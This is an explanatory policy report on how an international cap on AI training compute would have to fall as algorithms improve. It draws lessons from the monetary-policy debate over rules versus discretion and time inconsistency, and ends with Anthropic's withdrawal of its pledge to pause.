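# Rules versus discretion: what monetary policy can teach about lowering AI compute caps

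## What would a compute cap limit, and why would it have to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, several researchers and campaigners have proposed a worldwide cap to stop companies and governments from building AI systems that nobody could control. No binding international cap exists. A fixed cap would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same computation. To remain as effective as it was at first, the cap would have to fall year after year, and somebody would have to decide by how much.

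The parties to an agreement could fix future compute caps at the start, set them by formula, or leave them to experts. Economists have debated much the same choice for central banks, known as "rules versus discretion", since the 1930s. Little published work connects the two debates.

### What the cap counts

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model works through examples, mostly text. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A cap limits the total FLOP for the whole training run. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of the hardware.) The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and a factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

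The most common figure is 10^24 FLOP. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP (own calculation). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that such a run would cost around a million dollars. It would take two years on sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. On a thousand H100s, it would take about twelve days (own calculation, assuming the same efficiency of use).

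Proposals differ on how to count operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts operations on 32-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft agreement, counts the raw total or its equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. It also treats later adjustments to a finished model as training, so that a developer cannot escape the cap by stopping training and resuming it under another name.

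### Why limit computation and not capability

Supporters of a cap worry about what a model can do, and they use computation as a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists, and a test afterwards may come too late. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that anyone who holds the file of a model's weights can copy it, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before it begins, and inspectors who watch the chips can check the figure from outside. Arms control has a precedent for such a crude but measurable limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. As Scher and colleagues point out, a numerical limit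 leaves less room for dispute than a descriptive one.

The stand-in is loose, though. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reports her argument, lists several ways around a training cap. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without more training. A small model can learn from a large one's outputs (distillation) and come close to its abilities with a fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original run's computation.

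Part of Hooker's objection is to keeping the cap fixed, and lowering it over time would answer that part. It would not answer the rest, because the training total does not include extra thinking time after training.

### Effective compute

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate two kinds of progress that make AI cheaper. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more FLOP. Algorithms and data also improve, so each FLOP yields more capability, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency increases what a model trained at the compute limit can do, whereas cheaper hardware only lets more people train such a model.

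One can read the same progress in two directions, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does: as a fall in the computation needed for a fixed capability, or as a rise in capability for a fixed amount of computation. The first reading gives a convenient formula. Let C be the FLOP used in a training run and A the algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in a chosen base year. Effective compute, E, is then

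E = C × A

and it gives the amount of computation that would have produced an equally capable model with base-year methods. If A has risen to 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP does the work that 3 × 10^24 would have done in the base year.

Suppose a cap is meant to hold E at its first-day level. Since C = E/A, the permitted C must shrink by the same factor by which A grows. If efficiency multiplies by g every year, a cap that starts at C₀ must be C₀/gᵗ after t years. For example, if efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and the cap starts at 10^24, the cap must fall by two thirds every year, to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. If the cap stays at 10^24, a legal run after three years can have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25, which is 27 times the intended limit (own calculation).

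Tripling is a round figure at the low end of the evidence; Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The formula also simplifies by assuming that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs in equal proportion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test that assumption.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress (the growth of A) dramatically, even though researchers need computation for their experiments. It based this on a rough test, which catalogued past innovations, estimated the computation behind each, and counted how many would have fitted under a cap of a given size. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well. Their draft bans work that advances general AI capabilities and limits larger training runs to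 techniques from an approved list. If such a ban worked perfectly, A would stop growing and the cap would not have to fall. They do not count on this, and the monitoring in their draft is meant partly to detect progress that happens despite the ban.

As the cap falls, small, unmonitored clusters can reach it sooner. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but would reach the third-year cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in about 27 days (own calculation). Barnett warns that if efficiency keeps growing, dangerous training will eventually fit on hardware too small and too common for anyone to watch.

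### The proposed levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of a falling cap to a wide audience in a 2023 TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a shutdown of all large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The ceiling would fall over the following years to compensate for more efficient training. In that passage, he gives no starting figure or rate of reduction.

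Miotti's draft treaty, from later the same year, set two numerical thresholds. States would ban AI systems above the "Moratorium Threshold", and developers of systems above a much lower "Danger Threshold" would have to show that they follow safety rules. The treaty states that dangerous systems will need less computation as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, set his ceiling above every system trained up to then and added a second ceiling, of 10^20 FLOP/s, on the speed at which a model may run. He allows that better algorithms may call for a lower limit. A footnote adds that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year, and that if the most capable systems followed that trend, a limit on computation would not stay useful for very long.

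Two more plans from 2025 specify a ceiling. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call for a "pause button" for large training runs, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, combines a ban with licences. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the ceilings in the 2025 proposals. The table below adds Miotti's earlier treaty to their comparison.

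| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lesser duties above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 (safety rules) |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 (reporting) |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | none given |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) |

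The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. With efficiency tripling each year, that gap equals a little over six years of progress (own calculation), so the choice of starting level matters as much as several years of lowering it. The proposals differ in how much room they leave. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used for existing models such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also expected models at 10^24 FLOP to keep improving during the one or two years before any agreement took effect.

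None of this is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

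Some newer proposals limit something other than FLOP per model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as control over when systems above a given capability level appear. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. Its main example is a 15% cap, which Larsen and Dean roughly estimate would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The arithmetic above is for a cap on FLOP per model and does not apply to a cap on a share.

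### Caps and reporting thresholds

The best-known FLOP figure in force, the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, triggers extra duties rather than capping compute. Under the Act's *Article 51* (European Commission), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one with "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks. Providers may contest the presumption, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can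 use these powers to enforce the duties, but training a model above 10^25 FLOP does not in itself break the law.

A compute threshold, broadly defined, is any FLOP figure at which a legal consequence begins. Whether people push for a higher or lower figure depends heavily on whether that consequence is a ban or a duty. Legislators who want extra duties to fall only on the few leading developers will want the figure to rise as ordinary models grow past it. France and Germany pressed for such an increase to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the European Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A cap meant to hold capability steady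 has to fall instead. The European experience is therefore weak evidence about how a cap would fare, but it does show that officials with the power to revise a number may not use it promptly.

### Three ways to lower a cap

A preset decline schedule is a list of dates and levels that the parties write into the agreement at the start. In the tripling example, the cap would be 10^24 in the first year, 3.3 × 10^23 in the second, and so on. Everyone can see years ahead what the cap will be, but the schedule depends on a forecast of A that may be wrong.

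A formula would base the cap on a measurement instead of the forecast. The cap would equal its starting level divided by the latest published value of A, with no need for a new negotiation each time. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to adjust the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance, on a broad set of tests, with less computation than the previous best. They add that the science of such tests is immature and that a substantial safety margin would be needed for now.

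Under expert review, an appointed technical body resets the cap by its own judgement. Most of the drafts lean toward this approach. Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene a panel guided by the tests. Under Miotti's treaty, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and an international agency would adjust both of his thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a starting figure and a procedure by which a technical body proposes changes to it. Yudkowsky's article specifies the direction of change but not the method.

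### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve, issues a country's money and influences how much of it circulates and what it costs to borrow. Increasing the money supply or making borrowing cheaper tends to raise spending and employment for a while and prices later; tightening does the reverse. The bank has to make this choice repeatedly as conditions change, and there is an old dispute over how much of it should be fixed in law beforehand. Under a rule, the bank follows a number or formula set in advance. Under discretion, it chooses whatever policy looks best each time. By these definitions, a preset schedule and a formula for a compute cap are both rules, and expert review is discretion (own mapping).

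Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the classic case for rules in 1936, in *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy*. He argued that people who sign contracts and build factories need to know what will happen to money, and that if it depends on officials' judgement, every business has to guess what they will do next. Simons also thought that in a free society the legislature should set the rules itself rather than hand the power to an authority with a vague mandate. He was drawn to the simplest rule, a fixed quantity of money, but feared sudden changes in velocity, the number of times a unit of money is spent in a year. Until banking reform had brought those changes under control, he preferred a rule that kept a price index stable. Milton Friedman, who had studied at Chicago, also argued for rules in *A Program for Monetary Stability* in 1960, but based his case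 more on what officials cannot know. Monetary policy works after a long and variable delay, so a sensible correction may take effect when the economy needs the opposite, and Friedman held that the Federal Reserve's own decisions had often made American booms and slumps worse. He proposed that the stock of money should grow at a constant rate every year, and cared less about the exact rate than about choosing one and keeping to it.

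## Why might a well-meaning central bank break its own promises?

Simons and Friedman gave reasons to distrust officials' judgement. Defenders of discretion replied that a competent central bank can follow a good rule without being legally bound to it, and can depart from the rule when circumstances change. This reasoning implies that discretion can never do worse than a rule, and Fischer (1988) notes that it weakened the general case for rules until 1977. That year, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published an argument for rules that applies even to officials who are honest, well informed and in full agreement with the public. They won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work.

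### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where, for the good of society, nobody should build. Suppose the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But anyone can see that once a town is there, protecting it will be worth the expense, and a sensible government will do so. People therefore build houses, and army engineers then build dams and levees. The government ends up with houses and dams it didn't want, even though each of its decisions was the best one available at the time.

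A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which retells the example, mentions a blunter rule of never giving flood relief. That would work too, as long as people expected the government to stick to it after a flood.

Patents pose the same problem, which governments solved long ago. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which keeps the price high. Once the invention exists, the public would gain most if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone make the product. Hardly anyone proposes this, because inventors would expect cancellation and stop inventing. Governments instead fix the length of a patent in advance, weighing the incentive to invent against the years of high prices. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to think about monetary policy in the same way.

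They were arguing against a method borrowed from engineering, which picks the best correction at each moment given the current state of the system. It works for a rocket, whose course depends only on past and present corrections. People also respond to corrections they expect in the future. Take two periods, with government policies p₁ and p₂ and private actions x₁ and x₂, and let S measure how well society does. Since people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on p₂. When the second period arrives, the government adjusts p₂ until no further change would help:

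∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The best plan, drawn up before anyone has acted, has to meet a longer condition:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added term is the effect of expected policy on earlier behaviour. In the flood example, it is the number of houses that people build because they expect a dam. By the second period the houses are standing and the government can no longer change x₁, so the term drops out of its calculation. The two conditions agree only if expected policy has no influence on earlier behaviour, or if that influence does not affect S. Otherwise the best plan stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency.

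Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that keeps adjusting a tax credit for business investment. In each round, officials estimate how firms respond to the credit and choose the best policy on that basis. Firms then change their behaviour because the policy has changed, so officials must estimate again. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds, then got worse, and ended up clearly worse off than if officials had left the credit alone. The loss was about the same as if investment, output and the other target variables were on average 10% off target. In another run, the swings grew with every round. The simulations used invented economies with plausible numbers, so they show only that the method can backfire.

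### Why a surprise is tempting

In monetary policy, wages play the part of the houses. Employers and workers often agree pay a year or more ahead, on a guess about inflation. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more people. Kydland and Prescott write this as

u = u* + λ(πe − π)

where u is unemployment, π is inflation, πe is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive number. The "natural rate", u*, is the unemployment that remains when inflation turns out as expected. If λ were 0.5, two points of unexpected inflation would lower unemployment by one point (own example). Fully expected inflation lowers it by nothing.

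Governments also gain from surprise inflation because it reduces the real value of their debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation reduced its real value by about $10 billion. By comparison, the Federal Reserve's revenue from creating money that year was about $8 billion.

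A central bank with the public's interests at heart may want unemployment below its natural rate because, as Barro and Gordon explain, that rate can be too high from everybody's point of view. Someone deciding whether to take a job counts the take-home pay but ignores the income tax that the work would bring in for everyone else. Unemployment benefits also discourage work. People therefore work less than they would collectively like, and surprise inflation that gets more of them into work does some good. This explanation doesn't require a conflict between rich and poor, or between rulers and ruled. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households.

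### The calculation

Barro and Gordon reduced the problem to one line. The loss that the bank tries to keep small, on the public's behalf, is

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πe)

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second part is the benefit of surprise inflation. The numbers a and b are the weights on the harm and the benefit, respectively. The worked figures below use a = 1 and b = 4 (own calculation).

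People form πe first and write it into their contracts. The bank then picks π. At that point πe is a fixed number, so the bank asks only what one more unit of inflation would do. It would add aπ to the harm and b to the benefit. With inflation at zero, the next small increase does almost no harm and brings a benefit at a rate of 4, so the bank goes on. At 2 the harm is rising at a rate of 2, still less than 4. The bank stops where the two are equal:

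aπ − b = 0, so π = b/a = 4

Expected inflation does not appear in the answer. Whatever people expect, the bank's best choice is 4.

People can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of 4. If they expected zero or 2, the bank would set inflation higher than they expected. When they expect 4 and get 4, inflation doesn't surprise them, so output and employment are the same as they would have been without inflation. The harm from inflation remains, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8.

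If the bank can bind itself before anyone signs a contract, expected and actual inflation are always equal, so the term with b vanishes and the best inflation rate is zero, with a loss of zero. But if people believe a promise of zero inflation and the bank is still free to act, it can choose 4 and benefit from a four-point surprise. The loss is then 8 − 16 = −8, which is better than keeping the promise. The surprise works only once, because the next round of contracts will allow for it.

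| People expect | The bank chooses | Loss | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The bank keeps a promise that people believe |
| 0 | 4 | −8 | The bank breaks a promise that people believe |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Discretion |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | The bank keeps a promise that nobody believes |

In the table, choosing 4 leaves the bank 8 better off than choosing zero, whatever people expect. Barro and Gordon call this difference the temptation. But a bank that always gives in to it ends up with a loss of 8 instead of zero. The worst outcome is in the last row, where the bank causes a recession by fighting inflation after everyone has signed contracts that assume more of it.

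### What the result requires

The problem arises only if people have to commit themselves before the bank acts and the bank is free to choose afterwards. If workers and firms could rewrite every contract the moment the bank moved, the bank could not surprise them. The bank must also be tempted to break its promise. If b is zero, it chooses zero inflation of its own accord. A larger b raises inflation without raising employment. If inflation were twice as harmful (a = 2), the discretionary rate would fall from 4 to 2 (own calculation).

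Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people can partly predict policy. In an earlier model by William Nordhaus, people merely adjust their expectations to past inflation, and inflation still becomes excessive, though more slowly. *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (Chappell and McGregor, 2003) makes this point in reply to readers who find rational expectations far-fetched.

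The bank in the model takes the whole future into account, so shortsightedness isn't the problem either. Kydland and Prescott write that the case against giving policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". The bank has no way to make its future self consider how expected policy affects today's contracts. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and suggested that the US Congress might legislate monetary and budget rules that take effect only after two years. By then most contracts would reflect the new rules, and a surprise would be nearly impossible. Barro and Gordon added that a bank's fear for its reputation can partly replace a law as a restraint.

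### Did central banks give in?

American inflation was low in the early 1960s, climbed through the 1970s to around 10%, and fell in the 1980s. Barro and Gordon offered their model as an explanation of the climb. Alan Blinder, who went from Princeton to the Federal Reserve and was its vice chairman from 1994 to 1996, raised some of the sharpest doubts. Blinder (1997), in *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government*, drew on that experience to tell academics what they were missing. As Chappell and McGregor summarize his argument, officials who understand that they cannot hold unemployment below its natural rate will not try. Blinder (2019), in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn’t*, says the Fed reads its legal duty to seek "maximum employment" as bringing unemployment down to the natural rate and no further. In the model's terms, this comes close to setting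 b at zero.

Bennett McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected on similar grounds in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a bank with discretion need not use it as the model assumes, and can react to booms and slumps while keeping average inflation low. The Fed's later record supports him. Blinder recalls that nobody told him of any policy rule during his time there, yet inflation fell from 4% to 2% under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006.

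Chappell and McGregor report that Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that such objections misread the theory. It predicts that the bank will be stuck supplying the high inflation people expect, because moving to zero would cause a recession (the choice between 8 and 16 in the table), not that it will keep attempting surprises. This explains why a bank might put up with inflation, but it does not fully answer Blinder's point. A bank that aimed exactly at the natural rate would always choose somewhat less inflation than people expected, and expectations would follow it down to zero (own calculation, with squared penalties for missing either target). For the inflation to last, the bank must still want more employment than it can have. Alex Cukierman found an exception. If the bank cannot foresee the state of the economy and fears high unemployment more than low, the inflation bias returns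 even when its target is the natural rate.

The records of the Fed's policy committee help show whether it wanted too much employment in the 1970s. Chappell and McGregor read those from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. In 1970 one governor said that the unemployment staff projected would come with slower inflation was unacceptable to the country. During the recession of 1974, several members wanted to ease policy quietly to preserve the belief that the Fed was fighting inflation, which is close to the motive in the model. In January 1977 Burns warned that slower money growth would look like an attempt to frustrate a newly elected president. In 1978 the president of the St. Louis Fed compared the committee to an alcoholic who keeps taking one more small drink and always means to stop later.

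This evidence is suggestive, but it has weaknesses that Chappell and McGregor partly concede. They had to select their quotations, and they say their method cannot rigorously test one theory against another. Bradford DeLong looked at the same decade's deliberations and found no sign that anyone worried about broken commitments or disbelieved promises. Much of the material also fits a simpler explanation. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, observes that looser money raises output within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker will tend to loosen. Frank Morris, president of the Boston Fed, complained in 1976 that the forecasts always showed more growth with almost no extra inflation, because they did not extend far enough ahead. His complaint is evidence of a short horizon, which Kydland and Prescott's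 argument does not need. The pressure from the White House and Congress also fits the theory poorly, since the bank in the model goes wrong without political pressure.

### Mistaken beliefs

A rival explanation is that officials misunderstood the economy. Christina and David Romer argued in 2002 that policymakers first believed higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment, and later believed tight money would do little to reduce inflation. Athanasios Orphanides blamed misjudgements of the natural rate of unemployment. Chappell and McGregor cite a leading economist who put the natural rate of the mid-1970s at 5.4% around 1980, and at 6.0% in 1993. A Fed that aimed for the lower figure in good faith would have pushed unemployment 0.6 points too low, and outsiders could not have distinguished it from a Fed that had given in to the temptation to inflate.

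Officials and economists also overestimated how hard it would be to lower inflation. In 1979 Burns, by then out of office, told a meeting in Belgrade that social forces prevented central banks from ending inflation. Blinder (2005), in *What Have We Learned since October 1979?*, recalls how common such pessimism was. Otto Eckstein, a prominent forecaster, estimated that lowering the underlying inflation rate by one point would take ten "point-years" of unemployment, where one point-year is an unemployment rate one percentage point higher for a year. Under Paul Volcker, the Fed lowered inflation by 6.2 points between 1980 and 1985, which took about 14 point-years, or 2.3 per point (own calculation). A central bank that believed Eckstein's figure might well have tolerated inflation it could have brought down.

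Chappell and McGregor answer that the committee knew its choices risked more inflation, and that a mere mistake should not have lasted through years of contrary evidence. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the two estimates of the natural rate in the mid-1970s were made more than a decade apart.

Volcker's success is awkward for both sides. No law bound him, which supports McCallum. But he did announce targets for money growth, and later wrote that they had left the Fed "lashed to the mast", so he evidently felt the need for some restraint. The Fed had set those targets itself, however, and it dropped them in 1982. Its toughness also did not reduce the economic harm of lowering inflation: the 14 point-years were close to what an existing rule of thumb implied. According to the model, the harm should have been much smaller if people had believed Volcker from the start and adjusted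 their contracts. Either they did not believe him or expectations adjust more slowly than the model assumes.

### A statistical test

Ireland (1998) tested the model most directly in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*. He used a version in which the temptation increases with the natural rate of unemployment, so inflation should rise and fall with that rate over the decades. American data from 1960 to 1997 fitted this long-run pattern but not the model's predictions about movements from quarter to quarter. The test statistic for those predictions was 275, and anything above 29.6 would have rejected the model at the 0.1% level. Ireland thought this unsurprising for a theory of three short equations.

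The long-run result is real but modest evidence. Nonejad reproduced Ireland's central results from the same series with a different statistical method (*Reproducing the results in “Does the time-consistency problem explain the behavior of”*). Still, many theories predict that two series that each rise for twenty years and then fall will move together. Inflation also rose and fell in much the same way across the rich countries of the OECD, and *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* found that Ireland's version of the model fits only the United States, so it cannot explain the trend these countries shared. Doyle and Lam, who use data from other countries, point out that American data alone cannot settle which theory is right, because all the main ones are broadly consistent with them (*Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent*).

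Whether we should expect high inflation to return depends on which explanation is right. DeLong and John Taylor, who favour the account based on learning, think that economists and officials now know better and will not repeat the 1970s. Ireland wrote that high inflation would sooner or later return unless the Fed could commit itself more credibly to low inflation. In his model, inflation rose because of bad luck with the natural rate of unemployment and fell because of good luck, while the temptation to inflate never went away.

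## Would the authority over a compute cap face the same temptation?

A compute cap could meet both conditions of Kydland and Prescott's argument, early commitments and a later temptation. The commitments would be data centres and chip factories rather than wage contracts, so their flood plain example is a closer comparison than inflation. The mapping here and in the table below is this report's own.

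### Who builds, and who decides afterwards

Chip makers plan products and factories years before the first sale. Investors in data centres sign leases, order equipment and contract for electricity. AI developers reserve computing power and hire people for training runs they hope to do later. All of them have to guess how large a training run the law will allow by the time their investments pay off.

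The authority over the cap decides whether to make each reduction when it falls due, and it can loosen the limit without announcing a higher figure. If efficiency triples every year, skipping one annual reduction allows a model with three times the intended effective compute.

| | Inflation | Flood plain | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts early | Workers and employers | House builders | Chip makers, data-centre investors, AI developers |
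| What they cannot easily undo | Wage contracts | Houses | Factories, data centres, power contracts |
| Who acts afterwards | Central bank | Government | Authority over the cap |
| Promise | Low inflation | No dams | A falling cap |
| Temptation | More jobs through surprise inflation | Protecting a town that already exists | Using capacity that already exists |

A central bank gains jobs only from inflation that people did not expect. An authority could gain from relaxing a compute cap even if investors had counted on the relaxation, just as a government can gain from building a dam that everyone expected. It would gain less from a surprise, because few investors would have built the data centres needed to take advantage of the looser cap.

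Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authority values the harm from relaxing the cap at $300 billion a year, and that each dollar of capacity the cap leaves idle costs 20 cents a year. If investors expect the cap to hold, they end up with $0.5 trillion of capacity that it would idle. Keeping the cap then costs $100 billion a year, less than the harm from relaxing it, so the authority keeps it. If investors expect the authority to relax the cap, they build $2.5 trillion of such capacity. Keeping the cap would then cost $500 billion a year, more than the harm from relaxing it, so the authority relaxes it (own calculation).

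| Investors expect the authority to | The authority | Yearly loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| hold the cap | holds it | 100 |
| hold the cap | relaxes it | 300 |
| relax the cap | relaxes it | 300 |
| relax the cap | holds it | 500 |

Barro and Gordon's central bank gains from inflating no matter what people expect. The authority over a compute cap is better off keeping its promise if investors believed it and breaking it if they didn't, so either belief proves correct. Its better choice changes at $1.5 trillion of idle capacity, where holding the cap costs as much as relaxing it.

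If the authority valued the harm at more than $500 billion a year, it would hold the cap in every case. Many supporters of a cap think that training beyond it could end in catastrophe, and an authority that agreed would have little trouble keeping its word. Blinder argued much the same about central banks. But the authority would usually be deciding only whether to put off one reduction by a year, which might add only a little risk and save a lot of money.

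The problem is worse for computing than for the flood plain because a handful of companies own much of the world's AI computing power. House builders on the flood plain are many and small, and none of them builds in order to get a dam. A large AI company can take its own influence on the authority into account, and might build partly to make the cap too expensive to enforce.

### The money already committed

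By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in a securities filing of 2 November, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter (own calculation). The two totals probably overlap, because Anthropic rents computing power from some of the same companies.

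No compute cap exists, so companies did not make these commitments in the hope that an authority would relax one. A future authority would still be tempted to relax its cap from the first day, because companies have already invested. The temptation would grow with each year that a cap is delayed, since companies can still cancel an order at some cost but cannot undo a finished building.

The $3 trillion greatly overstates what a cap on training would idle. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s would take two years to train a model at the 10^24 limit, so a data centre with 100,000 of them could do it in under three hours (own calculation). For the rest of the year, its owner could run finished models for paying customers. The cap would mainly idle equipment that only giant training runs need, such as the fast links that let tens of thousands of chips work on one model. Chips also go out of date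 within several years, whereas houses last for generations. An authority that held firm through one generation of hardware might find it easier to do so through the next, if companies bought less of the new hardware.

Computing capacity that has already been built also makes cheating harder to stop. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in an afternoon, or in about 19 minutes once the limit had been cut by two thirds in each of two years (own calculation). Inspectors would have to watch every such site continuously, and the cost would rise with the number of sites.

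### Other reasons for breaking a promise

An authority can go back on a promise for reasons other than time inconsistency. One test for time inconsistency, which is this report's own, is whether the authority would have wanted to forbid the later change when it made the promise. For example, a government that promised not to build dams because it wanted no houses on a flood plain would have wanted to outlaw the dams at the time, so building them later would be time-inconsistent.

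An authority that wants to change the cap because of new information usually does not face the same temptation. If researchers discovered that models somewhat above the cap were harmless, the people who set it would want their successors to raise it, and a binding schedule would do damage by preventing that.

A government elected after the cap was set might drop it because its aims differ from the old government's, even if nobody had built anything. The old government might well have wanted to forbid this. But a binding rule that did so would protect one government's aims against the voters' later choice, and the rule would need a separate justification for that.

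Lobbying is harder to separate from time inconsistency because the two tend to occur together, since the owners of idle data centres have good reason to lobby. A lobbied authority gives way to companies that would profit at the public's expense. Time inconsistency can affect even an honest authority that nobody lobbies, because once the data centres are built, it concludes that the public would gain from using them. The remedy for lobbying is to put the decision out of the lobbyists' reach, for instance by giving it to an independent body, as some economists have proposed for carbon policy.

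### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

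Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures. In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements.

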